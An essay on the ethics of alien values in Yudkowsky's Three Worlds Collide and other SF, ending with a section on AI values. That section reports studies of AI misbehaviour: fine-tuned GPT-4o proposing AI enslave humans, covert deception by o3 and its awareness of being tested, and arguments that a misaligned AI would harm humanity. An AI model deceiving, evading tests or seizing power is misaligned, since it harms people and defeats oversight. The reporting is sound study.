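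The Superhappies' demands on human adults are much closer to meddling. They could answer that human heartbreak hurts them too, but if that justified interfering, people could forbid anything that upset them. Mill thought a bigot had no right to stop other people's worship just because it offended him. One reader asked how the Superhappies would even hear a human child's cry, since they had only just learned that humans existed and could choose not to go looking. The Superhappies can also turn off their sympathetic pain, so they could live beside unhappy humans, but they would do so only as a last resort.

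Human children make coexistence harder. The Lady 3rd promises to answer any child who calls for pain to stop, which closely resembles Mill's request for help. Human courts have also overruled parents to protect children in some disputes. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the US Supreme Court wrote that "parents may be free to become martyrs themselves" but may not make martyrs of children too young to choose. Judges have relied on that principle to order blood transfusions for the children of Jehovah's Witnesses, although adult Witnesses may refuse transfusions for themselves.

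The Superhappies could make a similar demand, that adults may keep their pain but children must have relief from theirs. This would intrude on human life much less than a merger, and it resembles the switch one reader suggested. The Lord Pilot would still have a reason to resist, because children who grew up without pain might never choose to feel it, and whoever controls how children grow up strongly influences what the species becomes.

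A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, tailcalled, pointed out that compulsory school and vaccination cross a child's boundaries, as sexual abuse does. People distinguish these by how much harm they do, and they disagree bitterly about what counts as harm. The same commenter thought humans and Babyeaters could coexist if humans cared only about the abuse of human children. One reader of the fifth part seemed to feel this way, asking why anybody should care about "some crystalline beasts". The story's crew do care about the Babyeater children, and it would be strange to call that a failure of tolerance.

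Carlsmith accepts that liberalism isn't neutral and needs force against those who reject it, which is probably the best reply on Yudkowsky's behalf. The Superhappies don't accept the human boundary, and they have the stronger ships. But when the Lady 3rd first presents her case, she asks whether the humans have options to offer, and Akon never asks her to leave consenting adults alone.

### The argument nobody had time for

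At their first conference about the Babyeaters, the crew give up on persuasion after a few sentences. Later the Lady 3rd asks Akon to think as quickly as he can, because children are dying in agony in the meantime. Human moral disputes have usually moved far more slowly. One reader of the third part remarked that countries don't usually go to war over female circumcision elsewhere, and thought there was good reason for this.

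Chinese footbinding is a related custom whose end is well documented. For centuries, families bound their young daughters' feet tightly enough to break the bones, largely because a girl with natural feet might not find a good husband. The Manchu emperors tried to ban the custom in the seventeenth century and gave up. From the 1870s, missionaries and Chinese reformers campaigned against it, explaining the damage it did and that the rest of the world did without it. They also formed societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In 1996, the political scientist Gerry Mackie cited figures from one rural county where the custom fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and almost zero by 1919.

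Mackie thought the promises mattered because no family could safely stop alone. Suppose natural feet are worth *h* to a family, a failed marriage costs it *m*, and a share *p* of other families will accept a bride with natural feet. Stopping is worthwhile if

*h* > (1 − *p*) × *m*

If *h* is a fifth of *m*, a family needs more than 80% of the others to accept its daughter. But families who have promised to marry their children to one another can stop binding at once, even if everybody else continues. Argument probably wasn't the only cause of the change. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates have argued that binding kept girls sitting still to spin and do other handwork, and that factory-made cloth removed the reason for it.

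The reformers also didn't have to change anyone's basic values, because Chinese parents already wanted their daughters to be healthy and well married. The Babyeaters value the sacrifice itself, so Yudkowsky would expect argument to fail with them. However, they also punish merciful parents as traitors, so it is hard to know how many comply out of conviction and how many out of fear. Those who comply out of fear might join a society like the Chinese ones if a stronger species protected them from execution.

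The Xenopsychologist also sounds too certain when she warns that the Babyeaters would hunt themselves to extinction if they saw their error. Their rule about reasonable mistakes might spare a whole species that had misjudged its oldest custom, though the Babyeaters who first accepted that rule killed everyone who didn't.

The greatest objection to slow persuasion is that children would keep dying in the meantime. At ten children a year for each of a billion adults, 400 billion would die during forty years of patient argument. Yudkowsky therefore didn't need an artificial deadline to make the crew impatient with the Babyeaters.

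The dispute between humans and Superhappies has no such urgency. The Superhappies planned to transform the Babyeaters first, and they could have left without settling whether humans should keep heartbreak and embarrassment. Before leaving, the Lady 3rd needed to know only whether the humans would defend the Babyeaters or warn them, and she asked this after Akon had accepted her terms. The two species could then have argued for a generation while the Superhappies treated any child whose parents agreed. Humans would have seen how those children grew up, and the Superhappies would have had time to learn why some adults still refused.

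## How do other works of fiction treat alien values?

Octavia Butler's Xenogenesis novels, *Dawn* (1987), *Adulthood Rites* (1988) and *Imago* (1989), are probably the closest parallel in fiction to the Superhappies' offer. In them, humans argue for a generation with aliens who want to change them.

### Octavia Butler's gene trade

In *Dawn*, Lilith Iyapo wakes aboard a living spaceship 250 years after a nuclear war. An alien species, the Oankali, has picked up the few survivors and made the Earth habitable again. The humans may go home, but any children they have must be part Oankali. The Oankali have a third sex, the ooloi, who can read and rearrange genes, and an ooloi assembles each child from its parents' genetic material. The Oankali have traded genes with other species before, and they compare their need for new genes to the human need to breathe.

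The Oankali change too, and they want the changes. They are fascinated by cancer, because cells that grow without limit could help them reshape their own bodies. The Superhappies take on jokes and art only as compensation, with no sign that they wanted either. Butler's aliens therefore have more to gain from a bargain, but they are less willing to accept a refusal. When Lilith's lover Joseph refuses the pleasure that an ooloi called Nikanj offers him, Nikanj replies that his body has made a different choice. After other humans kill Joseph, Nikanj uses Joseph's DNA to make Lilith pregnant without asking her, and tells her that she is ready. The Lady 3rd also thinks she knows what humans really want, but she tells Akon so and asks for his answer.

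The pleasure has a drawback, because once an ooloi has bonded with a human couple, the two find each other's touch unpleasant unless the ooloi is there to link them. The Superhappies expect their own gift, untranslatable 2, to deepen human love, but nobody aboard the *Impossible* asks whether it would change ordinary affection.

The Oankali justify themselves by arguing that humans are both intelligent and hierarchical, a combination they think will always lead humans to destroy themselves. Butler partly agreed. In a 2000 interview with Charles Brown, she recalled hearing the Reagan administration talk about "winnable" nuclear wars and wondering, "What if he meant it?" She told another interviewer that there must be something genetically wrong with people who fell for such talk. Someone could test the Oankali's prediction by leaving some humans alone and waiting. The Superhappies don't rely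 on any such prediction, because they could still find heartbreak intolerable even after watching humans live in peace for ten thousand years.

Butler's characters do eventually run the test. Whenever the Oankali trade genes with another species, one group, the Akjai, stays unchanged. Lilith's son Akin, who is part Oankali, argues that humans need an Akjai too. The Oankali are certain that a human colony would destroy itself, but they give in and make Mars just habitable enough for people who want human children. A reserve like this would also keep repeated mergers from erasing a species' original values, because some members would always hold them. The Superhappies might find it harder to allow a reserve, since they would share the pain of everyone in it.

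The critic Erika Nelson reads the trilogy as a parallel to slavery and colonisation. The hybrid children feel they have betrayed their human side, but the Oankali have so much power that the children never had a real alternative. By the end of *Imago*, the last holdouts on Earth are giving in more willingly. The narrator, Jodahs, has healed their diseases and is plainly fond of them. But Jodahs is an ooloi, whose scent and touch make humans want to stay, so it is hard to tell whether Jodahs persuades them or drugs them. Akon's happiness at the end of the Normal Ending raises the same doubt.

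### Killings that turn out to be gifts

Understanding does far more good in Orson Scott Card's *Speaker for the Dead* (1986). On the planet Lusitania, human colonists live behind a fence, near a forest species called the pequeninos. The colonists find Pipo, the scientist who knew the pequeninos best, cut open on a hillside with his organs laid out around him. Years later his son Libo dies the same way. Both deaths look like torture by creatures who had seemed to be friends.

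But a pequenino who is cut open like this takes root and becomes a tree that can think and father children. The pequeninos give this "third life" only to those who have earned great honour. They expected Pipo and Libo to perform the ceremony on a pequenino friend. When each man refused to kill, they gave him the honour instead, and they are horrified to learn that humans simply die.

The two species had the same values on this point. Both want to honour their friends, and neither wants to destroy them. They disagreed about a fact of biology, and once both know the truth, neither has a reason to do it again. The Babyeaters have a term for what went wrong, the "reasonable mistake".

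In *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, the crew laugh at the first translated message, which contains the words "therefore you eat babies". A day later nobody is laughing, because the aliens really do eat their young. As the crew learn more about the custom, it becomes easier to understand but harder to excuse.

One of Card's characters sorts strangers by how well people can understand them. A *raman* belongs to another species but counts as a person, while a *varelse* is so alien that no conversation is possible. She says the difference "is not in the creature judged, but in the creature judging", so people who call a species varelse may only be admitting their own failure. Card's scheme has no obvious place for a species like the Babyeaters, whom humans understand but can't bear. The Babyeaters converse well enough to send a philosophical treatise, but the crew still consider war.

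The title of *Speaker for the Dead* refers to someone who tells the truth about a dead person's life. In an introduction written in 1991, Card explained that a speaker would have to give the person's own "self-story", including what they had meant to do and what they regretted. Knowing that story changes how we judge Pipo's killers. A speaker for a dead Babyeater would describe a parent who loved a hundred children, helped to eat ninety-nine of them and was proud of it. The children who were eaten would also need speakers to tell their stories.

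Card leaves one horror that explanation doesn't remove. Many female pequeninos become pregnant while still tiny, and their young eat their way out of them. The human visitors learn this and make a treaty anyway. But this is how pequenino bodies work, not a sacrifice the species chooses to keep.

### A species behind a blockade

Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's *The Mote in God's Eye* (1974) starts from a problem much like the one the Babyeaters' ancestors faced. The Moties are an ancient species confined to one star system, and a Motie who goes too long without becoming pregnant falls fatally ill. Their numbers always outgrow their resources, their civilisation collapses in war, and the survivors start again. This has happened so often that they consider anyone who believes in a permanent solution mad and call him Crazy Eddie.

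Limiting births doesn't help, because the descendants of those who cheat eventually outnumber everyone else. Suppose 1% of Moties ignore a limit and double their numbers every generation, while the other 99% hold steady. After seven generations there are 128 cheats for every 99 who obey. The Babyeaters solved this problem by punishing anyone who spared a child. The Moties might have become roughly like them if they had learned to treat restraint as sacred.

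The Moties' way of life frightens the humans more than it revolts them. If the Moties escaped and doubled their numbers every twenty-five years, the population of one full planet would fill a thousand planets in about 250 years. The human Empire considers exterminating them but decides to blockade their only way out permanently. Neither species has to change, but the Moties' civilization keeps collapsing. In the sequel, *The Gripping Hand* (1993), the blockade begins to fail, and humans offer a parasite that lets a Motie live without breeding. Many Moties would presumably be glad to lose the compulsion to breed, whereas the Babyeaters turned down a similar cure.

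Yudkowsky almost certainly borrowed his starlines from these books. In both settings, ships use an Alderson drive to jump between particular pairs of stars. Niven and Pournelle named theirs after Dan Alderson, a programmer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory who worked out its rules for them. In *The Gripping Hand* a new route opens when a star ignites, and in *Three Worlds Collide* the Confessor closes one by blowing a star up. (Yudkowsky probably took the title "kiritsugu" from fiction too. In the Japanese visual novel *Fate/stay night*, Kiritsugu Emiya repeatedly killed a few people to save many, which may be why the Confessor flinches at the name.)

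Some readers wanted isolation for the Babyeaters as well. A commenter under *In Praise of Baby-Eating* would have gone home, written "here be dragons" on the star map, and advised the third ship to do the same. That would spare humans from having to think about the Babyeaters' children, who would still be eaten.

The same commenter thought Yudkowsky was less original than others supposed, since Murray Leinster had used game theory in "First Contact" in 1945. In Leinster's story, a human ship and an alien one meet at the Crab Nebula, which both have come to study. Neither captain dares to leave, in case the other follows him home. They solve this by swapping ships, after each crew has removed anything that might reveal where its planet is. By then a human and an alien have become friends over dirty jokes. Leinster's aliens want much the same things as humans, so the captains only have to solve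 the problem of trust.

### Intelligence without anyone to persuade

Peter Watts's *Blindsight* (2006) questions whether aliens need to have values that humans could recognise. The crew of the *Theseus* meet the scramblers, which are highly intelligent but apparently not conscious. Human speech is full of talk about selves and feelings, so a scrambler that decodes it spends effort and gets nothing useful. It therefore treats the signal as a kind of virus. Since allies don't send viruses, it takes even the words "We come in peace" as an attack.

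The narrator realises that the scramblers are "not even capable of hostility". They do not act out of grievance or sacred custom, so the humans have nothing to argue against, and talking only makes matters worse. The ship's linguist resists this explanation because she has built her life on the belief that communication resolves all conflict. She also points out that the commander who proposed it may be wrong.

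The scramblers don't ask humans to change. The soldier Amanda Bates suggests that people could engineer themselves back into unconsciousness to improve their chances, but she doubts this would be much of a win, asking what the difference is between being dead and "just not knowing you're alive". The Superhappies' changes would leave humans conscious and able to enjoy the result. The crew of the *Theseus* plan to wait for the enemy and destroy it along with themselves, much as the Lord Pilot first proposes to do at the nova.

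The scramblers also show a gap in the Lady 3rd's method. She wants to combine utility functions, and a creature can have consistent goals without feeling anything, so her method, strictly applied, would give the scramblers a share of the settlement. But she cares about other species because she feels what they feel, and a scrambler feels nothing. The story leaves open whether she would compromise with such a creature or treat it as part of the environment.

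A commenter under *In Praise of Baby-Eating* compared the scramblers in *Blindsight* with the unconscious infants in the Superhappies' settlement. The lack of conscious experience makes the scramblers frightening, but under the settlement it makes the infants acceptable to eat. Anyone who agreed to the settlement would need a very reliable test for consciousness, because the infants would still scream and object.

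In *Best SFF Novels of the Decade* (2011), the novelist Elizabeth Bear could think of only one novel besides Peter Watts's *Blindsight* bold enough to treat consciousness as self-destructive, Kurt Vonnegut's *Galápagos* (1985). In Vonnegut's novel, humanity's distant descendants are small-brained, seal-like creatures that do far less harm than we do. A blogger at Classics of Science Fiction, in *BLINDSIGHT by Peter Watts* (2026), finds Watts's premise much easier to accept now that billions of people talk to chatbots, which the blogger hopes are not self-aware.

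### Waiting for happiness to arrive

A later story by one of Yudkowsky's readers leaves out negotiation. In *What I did in the hedonium shockwave, by Emma* (2026), by the blogger ozymandias, a girl aged six and a half describes the last days before Earth is reached by a wave of hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Emma knows that it is turning the stars into happiness. She expects candy for dinner every day, a mermaid toy that really works and a pink Pokéball. Her school has replaced maths with storytime. Her father has thrown out the calendars because they make her mother cry, so Emma writes the numbers 1 to 10 on paper to cross off the days.

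Readers disagreed about what would happen on the last day. One thought the wave would tear people apart for materials, unlike the Superhappies, who turn existing people into happier ones. Another had assumed that people would join some kind of paradise, because a civilisation that wanted to rescue the universe would surely announce its plans and listen to objections. A third had welcomed the wave and found the darker interpretation much more bittersweet, but would still accept that outcome to end the suffering on Earth.

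Emma's excitement is a problem for the Lady 3rd's argument from children. Emma has no theories about the value of pain, and she can't wait for the wave, but what she is looking forward to probably isn't coming. A child who cries over a broken finger knows that it hurts, but that doesn't make the child a good judge of a plan to remake the species.

The story reminded one reader of "True Names" (2008), a novella by Cory Doctorow and Benjamin Rosenbaum. A swarm of tiny machines called Brobdignag spreads through space, turning everything it meets into more of itself. Minds have arisen in the swarm's patterns, though its enemies take it for a mindless plague. These minds store the memories of the civilisations the swarm replaced, and some of them want it to stop spreading. As with Card's pequeninos, the aliens seem less horrible once understood, but the understanding comes too late to help anyone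 the swarm has already consumed.

### Humans on both sides

Most of these works put humans in only one position. In Butler's trilogy they resist powerful aliens who want to improve them, and in *The Mote in God's Eye* they decide what to do about a dangerous species they have trapped. Card comes closest to combining the two positions. His hero once nearly exterminated an alien species and now carries its last surviving queen, but she has forgiven humans and doesn't want to reform them. A reader could sympathise with Butler's resisters and then want to rescue the Babyeaters' children, without noticing that these reactions may need different principles. Yudkowsky puts humans in both positions within a single day.

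When the Superhappies' first message arrives in *The Super Happy People*, Akon wearily wonders whether these aliens "molest kittens". He soon realises that, to them, humans are the ones who molest kittens. He reflects that it "doesn't seem that bad from in here", which an adult Babyeater could say just as sincerely. He is also faintly ashamed that his crew learned about the eaten children and went on working "with only tears". While the Lady 3rd describes human children calling for their pain to stop, the narration includes the sentence "They're a lot like our own children, really." *Three Worlds Decide* repeats nearly the same words about the young Babyeaters.

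The crew notice the parallel as well, and it bothers them. When the Master of Fandom presents their plan to alter the Babyeaters by force, Akon begins to ask about "the analogous treatment" of humans. The Master replies that the crew's comments pointed this out extensively.

| Rule | Result for Babyeater children | Result for humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave other species alone** | Adults go on eating them | They keep pain and heartbreak |
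| **Stop suffering wherever it happens** | Somebody rescues them | The Superhappies change them |

The crew want to rescue the children and keep their own pain, but neither rule allows both. One reader of *Three Worlds Decide* thought the two cases were too different to compare. A rule against only the worst suffering would indeed distinguish being digested alive from heartbreak. But someone has to set the threshold, and the humans set it just above the suffering they are used to. They may be right, but people who were simply biased toward accepting familiar suffering would set it in the same place.

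The neatness of this arrangement limits Yudkowsky's story. He designed both species to make the comparison work, and readers meet them only briefly. Butler's three novels follow people who accept the trade, people who refuse it, and children born because of it. No child of humans and Superhappies speaks in Yudkowsky's story, so nobody can tell Akon what the merger is like for someone who has never known anything else.

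In the seventh part of *Three Worlds Collide*, the crew get the combination that neither rule allows, but only by destroying the star Huygens. Butler's resisters have no such option, and they get their colony on Mars only because a child of both species speaks for them.

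## What does the story show about the values of AI systems?

Yudkowsky left working AI out of *Three Worlds Collide*, but on 29 January 2009, the day before the first part appeared, he published *Value is Fragile*, an essay about what a powerful AI with the wrong values would do to the future. He argued that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise them. This claim is much easier to believe about machines than about the story's two alien species.

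### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky was answering people who would happily leave the galaxy to strange beings with their own purposes. He would welcome such beings too, even if he could never understand their pleasures or life stories. But he doesn't think they would appear by default, and he expects most minds without human values to produce something dull.

His first example is boredom. A mind that had almost every human value but didn't mind repetition might work out the best possible experience and then replay it forever.

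Yudkowsky thinks that most minds would explore only as much as is useful. This is his response to the objection that every intelligent mind needs something like boredom, since an agent that never tried anything new would miss better options. Suppose a machine will live for a billion days and has a thousand experiences to choose from. It can try each of them once in a thousand days, a millionth of its life, and then repeat the best one for the rest. The machine has no reason to stop, though a person would soon be sick of the repetition.

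People often explain the idea with a telephone number. If you dial nine of the ten digits correctly, you don't reach somebody who is 90% like your friend. One sceptical reader answered that human values are more like a phone book. If you lose one number, you can still call everyone else. Similarly, the reader argued, people can lose their taste for fishing or snorkelling without becoming worthless.

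The better comparison depends on how values combine. Suppose a future is scored from 0 to 1 on each of ten values, and it gets 0 on one and 1 on the rest. Its worth is 0.9 if we average the scores and 0 if we multiply them. Yudkowsky doesn't need every value to work like a digit. He wrote that only some losses would destroy everything, though more than one would.

The phone book also leaves out what a powerful machine does with values it lacks. Suppose a future's worth to humans is

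√(joy × variety)

and there are 100 units of resources to spend. Humans would spend 50 on each, for a worth of 50. A machine that cares only about joy would spend all 100 on joy, for a worth of 0. It has nothing against variety, but variety uses up resources that could produce more joy.

This is why Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, don't expect an AI with some human values to give us part of what we want. They make the argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A machine that spent 1% of its resources on the whole human formula would produce a worth of 0.5, or 1% of the best possible result, and 1% of a galaxy is a great deal. A machine that had learned only half the formula would produce nothing of worth. They think the hard part is getting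 an AI to care about us in precisely the right way, even slightly.

### What the alien species keep

Neither alien species inherited its morals from humans, so by the essay's standard neither should produce anything of much worth. But the Babyeaters have friendship, honour, science and fiction, and the Superhappies are curious, truthful and kind. The crew also care intensely about the Babyeater children, as nobody would about a paperclip. A later commenter thought the essay flatly contradicted the story, arguing that natural selection will keep producing animals that feel pleasure and pain, and that an octopus's life is worth less than a human's but more than a paperclip.

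Another commenter agreed but separated the question of whether we care how an alien's life goes from the question of whether it wants what we want. The crew can want to save a Babyeater child without sharing its values. Somebody else imagined that humans had died out and intelligent octopuses had built a civilisation with art and science, and thought it would contain nothing of value because no humans would be there to value it. The commenter who had separated the two questions disagreed, because people already care about what happens after their deaths and so could value that civilisation now. This commenter would have given something up to flip a switch that let it arise.

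Yudkowsky himself expected evolved aliens to be closer to us than a runaway AI. In the comments on his essay in 2009, he gave rough chances that each would have something like three human traits:

| | Evolved aliens | A paperclip-making AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Pleasure and pain** | High | Medium |
| **A desire for steady novelty** | Medium | Low |
| **A sense of humour** | Low | Low |

He reasoned that learning from reward and punishment evolves easily, whereas humour depends on a much more unusual history. By these estimates, the aliens in the story are a mild case of alien values. The essay's central claim is too strong if it covers every evolved species, but it could still be true of machines.

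### Babyeaters or paperclips?

In the comments on *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, Carl said he would rather have a Babyeater world than paperclips. Yudkowsky reminded him how slowly the children die, and said he would take the paperclips himself, as long as the machine making them wasn't simulating sentient beings.

One reader took him to prefer paperclips even to a universe that contained both humans and Babyeaters. Suppose, the reader went on, that the Babyeater captain felt the same way and they both knew it. Would Yudkowsky press a button that exterminated humanity? The question assumes more than he had said. If human civilisation is worth *H*, a Babyeater civilisation is worth −*B*, and paperclips are worth nothing, then choosing paperclips over the Babyeaters alone requires only that

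*B* > 0

Choosing them over a universe with both species requires

*B* > *H*

which is a much more extreme view. Somebody who held it would have a reason to end both civilisations if they could not be separated. The Babyeaters might hold the same view about humans, who spare their young.

Richard Hollerith, another commenter, changed the example because a universe of paperclips might evolve into something interesting after billions of years. He asked about an AI that piled all the matter it could reach into enormous black holes, from which nothing interesting could ever come. Yudkowsky chose the black holes over the Babyeaters "of course". Hollerith was horrified, because he thought the AI's goal was the most evil he could imagine. It destroyed all potential for good, whereas he saw suffering as a passing experience, like a bad case of flu. Yudkowsky told him that he was now officially as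 weird as a Yudkowskian alien.

Yudkowsky considers a Babyeater universe worse than an empty one, although the phrase "almost nothing of worth" in his essay suggests that an empty universe is the worst outcome. The Babyeater universe is worse because the Babyeaters resemble us. Unlike a paperclip factory, they have children who can talk, feel pain and be afraid. An AI with some human values could therefore do more harm than an AI with none. For example, a machine that wanted as many living people as possible, but didn't care how they felt, might fill the galaxy with miserable people.

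### Would human wishes converge?

The argument with Hollerith soon turned to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004 as a goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together, and then act on the wishes they came to share. If two people's wishes would still be as far apart as Yudkowsky's and Hollerith's, the AI might have little to act on.

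A commenter called Anna asked Yudkowsky how likely various explanations of the disagreement were: that Hollerith would change his mind if he knew more and thought faster, that everyone else would come to agree with Hollerith, or that two fairly normal people could still differ this much even then. Yudkowsky thought there was almost no chance that everyone would come to agree with Hollerith, because he thought Hollerith had reached his view by an unusual series of steps.

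He gave two figures for Hollerith changing his mind, because "knew more, thought faster" can mean different things. He was 95% sure that a substantial fraction of the reasonable interpretations would change Hollerith's mind, and about 80% sure that most would. That leaves about a 20% chance that at least half would not. An engineer building CEV would then have to choose an interpretation, and that choice could determine whose values survived.

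Hollerith called it absurd to make up such numbers and thought they would give readers a false impression of careful thought. He wanted Yudkowsky to name something that would cause a person to adopt or abandon his view. Anna defended rough numbers because they make mistakes easier to spot. She gave perhaps a 10% chance that 95% of humans would converge on a goal something like Hollerith's under at least one reasonable method. Her reason was that he was looking for a goal that wasn't arbitrary, and other people might reach it by other routes.

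Another commenter said they would rather be a Babyeater than live in a universe that ended in paperclips or black holes. They thought the disagreement showed that human morality was less unified than Yudkowsky believed, and predicted that the results of CEV would horrify him. A few first reactions in a blog thread don't show what people would want after long reflection, but these commenters ranked an empty universe and a cruel one in opposite orders even though they had read the same posts and had similar interests.

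### Aliens as the hopeful case

In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith uses the Babyeaters to illustrate Yudkowsky's distrust of nature and intelligence. An ordinary atheist doesn't expect God to make things turn out well, and what Carlsmith calls a deep atheist doesn't expect nature or intelligence to do so either. The Babyeaters' custom came from nature, and when they later became intelligent enough to end it, they used that intelligence to defend it. If intelligence doesn't bring goodness, then making an AI more intelligent won't make it kind.

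Carlsmith also notes that this pessimism depends on how much a person wants from the future. Someone who wants only an end to suffering has some reason for optimism, since most arrangements of matter contain nothing that can feel. Yudkowsky wants something much more specific, which most arrangements would not provide.

In a 2022 post that he developed with Rob Bensinger, Soares recommended *Three Worlds Collide* for its "genuinely different" alien minds. He guessed that a future run by a random alien species would probably be better than an empty universe but far worse than one run by humans. He expected a future run by a misaligned AI to be far worse than the alien one, because aliens and humans have at least been through similar processes, and evolution sometimes produces creatures that care about others. He considered the opposite argument, that aliens might do worse than a machine because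 they share enough of our concerns to cause horrors, but he guessed that the overlap would help on balance.

Soares's estimates depend heavily on whether aliens and AIs would be conscious. He put the chance that many advanced alien species are conscious at about a quarter to a third. He thought it 90% likely that fewer than one in a hundred superintelligent AIs would be conscious, if hundreds were produced at random. He warned that these numbers were rough and unstable. Nobody has a theory of consciousness that could be used to check them.

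The fifth chapter of the 2025 book also uses invented aliens. It opens with a parable about bird-like creatures who feel that a nest is correct only if it contains a prime number of stones. They closely resemble the Pebblesorters and are much gentler than the Babyeaters. *Orthogonality*, from If Anyone Builds It, continues the conversation between two of the birds. One hopes that aliens would eventually notice what they were missing and put the right number of stones in their homes, since it would take so little effort. The other replies that this would never be a priority for them. She can imagine love and friendship evolving in quite a few species, but she is less optimistic about a machine that such aliens might build by accident.

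The birds illustrate the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind's intelligence and its ultimate goals can vary independently. Yudkowsky and Soares support it with an example about tiny titanium cubes. A person who desperately needed money could work out how to make and sell as many cubes as possible, and wouldn't stop after noticing that cubes are dull. Another mind, even one that could pass an ethics exam, could use the same calculations to choose its actions directly, without wanting money or anything else.

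The thesis shows only that such a mind is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares need claims about how training works to argue that engineers will probably build one. In "Brittle Unpredictable Proxies", from *If Anyone Builds It*, they predict that a trained AI will pursue something strange and pointless by our standards, even if its makers don't ask for anything foolish and it doesn't resent them, and that humanity would die as a side effect. The Superhappies, by contrast, set out to change humans because they care about them.

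### Does the argument prove too much?

Robin Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky about AI on their old blog, reviewed the book in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). He thought its reasoning applied to any descendants whose values change. If nobody can predict what a mind will want once it leaves the conditions that shaped it, then nobody can predict what our great-grandchildren will want, and they too will be more powerful than anyone who stayed the same. Hanson also doubted that happiness is rare among possible minds. He questioned whether people must get everything right at the start, since they may have a long time to reward some behaviour and discourage the rest.

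One reply under the review compared values to an engine, which random changes to the blueprint will ruin but a good engineer can modify safely. Likewise, creatures who love fun can choose to make others who love it. This answers part of the objection, but it implies that unplanned cultural change is dangerous too. In *Three Worlds Collide*, several centuries of such change produce a society that has legalised rape, and Yudkowsky presents that society as arguably better than ours. He evidently trusts human descendants to change a great deal without losing everything, perhaps because they keep human brains. An AI has no human brain, though it learns from what humans have written.

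### Minds made from human text

Nobody in the story learns values from another species. The Babyeaters and Superhappies evolved among their own kind and met humans as adults. In this respect, a language model is more like a child raised by humans than like these aliens, because developers train it to predict an enormous amount of human writing and then adjust it with feedback on its answers.

In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith argues that AI motives may not have to be alien, because a language model acquires concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early on and later training can draw on them. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene. Carlsmith adds that fairly simple training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He argues that people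 who count each alarming incident as evidence that AI is hard to align should also count the many times when nothing went wrong.

The main counterargument is that predicting people doesn't require being like them. An actor can play a murderer, and there is no obvious reason why a model that predicts both saints and murderers would become like either. Carlsmith himself thinks it quite plausible that we would find current systems' motives strange if we understood them properly.

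Experiments support parts of both arguments. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, and fitted a utility function to the answers. Larger models chose more consistently. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Favouring one nation over another is a common human failing, but hardly anyone would have asked for this preference. The method may exaggerate such preferences, because a model that has to choose will appear to have a preference even if it has none.

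In work that *Nature* published in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't requested and wasn't told about. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, sometimes proposing that AI should enslave humans, while the original model almost never gave such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class. So, besides learning to write bad code, the model apparently took on the character of someone who would give it to an unsuspecting user, a type common in human writing.

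In another study from 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and varied how much of the training text described AI systems behaving badly or well. Extra text about misbehaving AI made the models choose badly more often in tests, while extra text about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%. Stories about AI may therefore help shape real AI systems.

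All this suggests that AI systems take much of their behaviour from human material, including its villains. It doesn't show that they care about what humans care about, or that their good behaviour would last if they became far more powerful. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception before acting. Its rate of covert misbehaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the model also became more likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may explain some of the improvement. Some of its private reasoning used ordinary words so peculiarly that Carlsmith found it creepy and got the impression of a "strange, alien mind".

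Carlsmith doesn't think that strangeness has to be fatal. Value is fragile when a very powerful agent pursues slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it can, and he would rather not build such an agent. Yudkowsky uses "sovereign" for an AI that people could safely leave to shape the whole future without accepting correction, and its values would have to be almost exactly right. Carlsmith wants AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, even if its reasons for refusing aren't very human. An image classifier can be useful even though it makes mistakes no person would make, and he thinks something similar might be true of a safe assistant. But he calls relying on this extremely dangerous once machines are smarter than we are.

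The Superhappies behave like a sovereign whose values are nearly right. They share more with humans than Yudkowsky expects of any AI, listen to objections, and offer to change themselves. But they don't leave when the Lord Pilot says no. If they had, their strange idea of a good life would not have harmed humanity.
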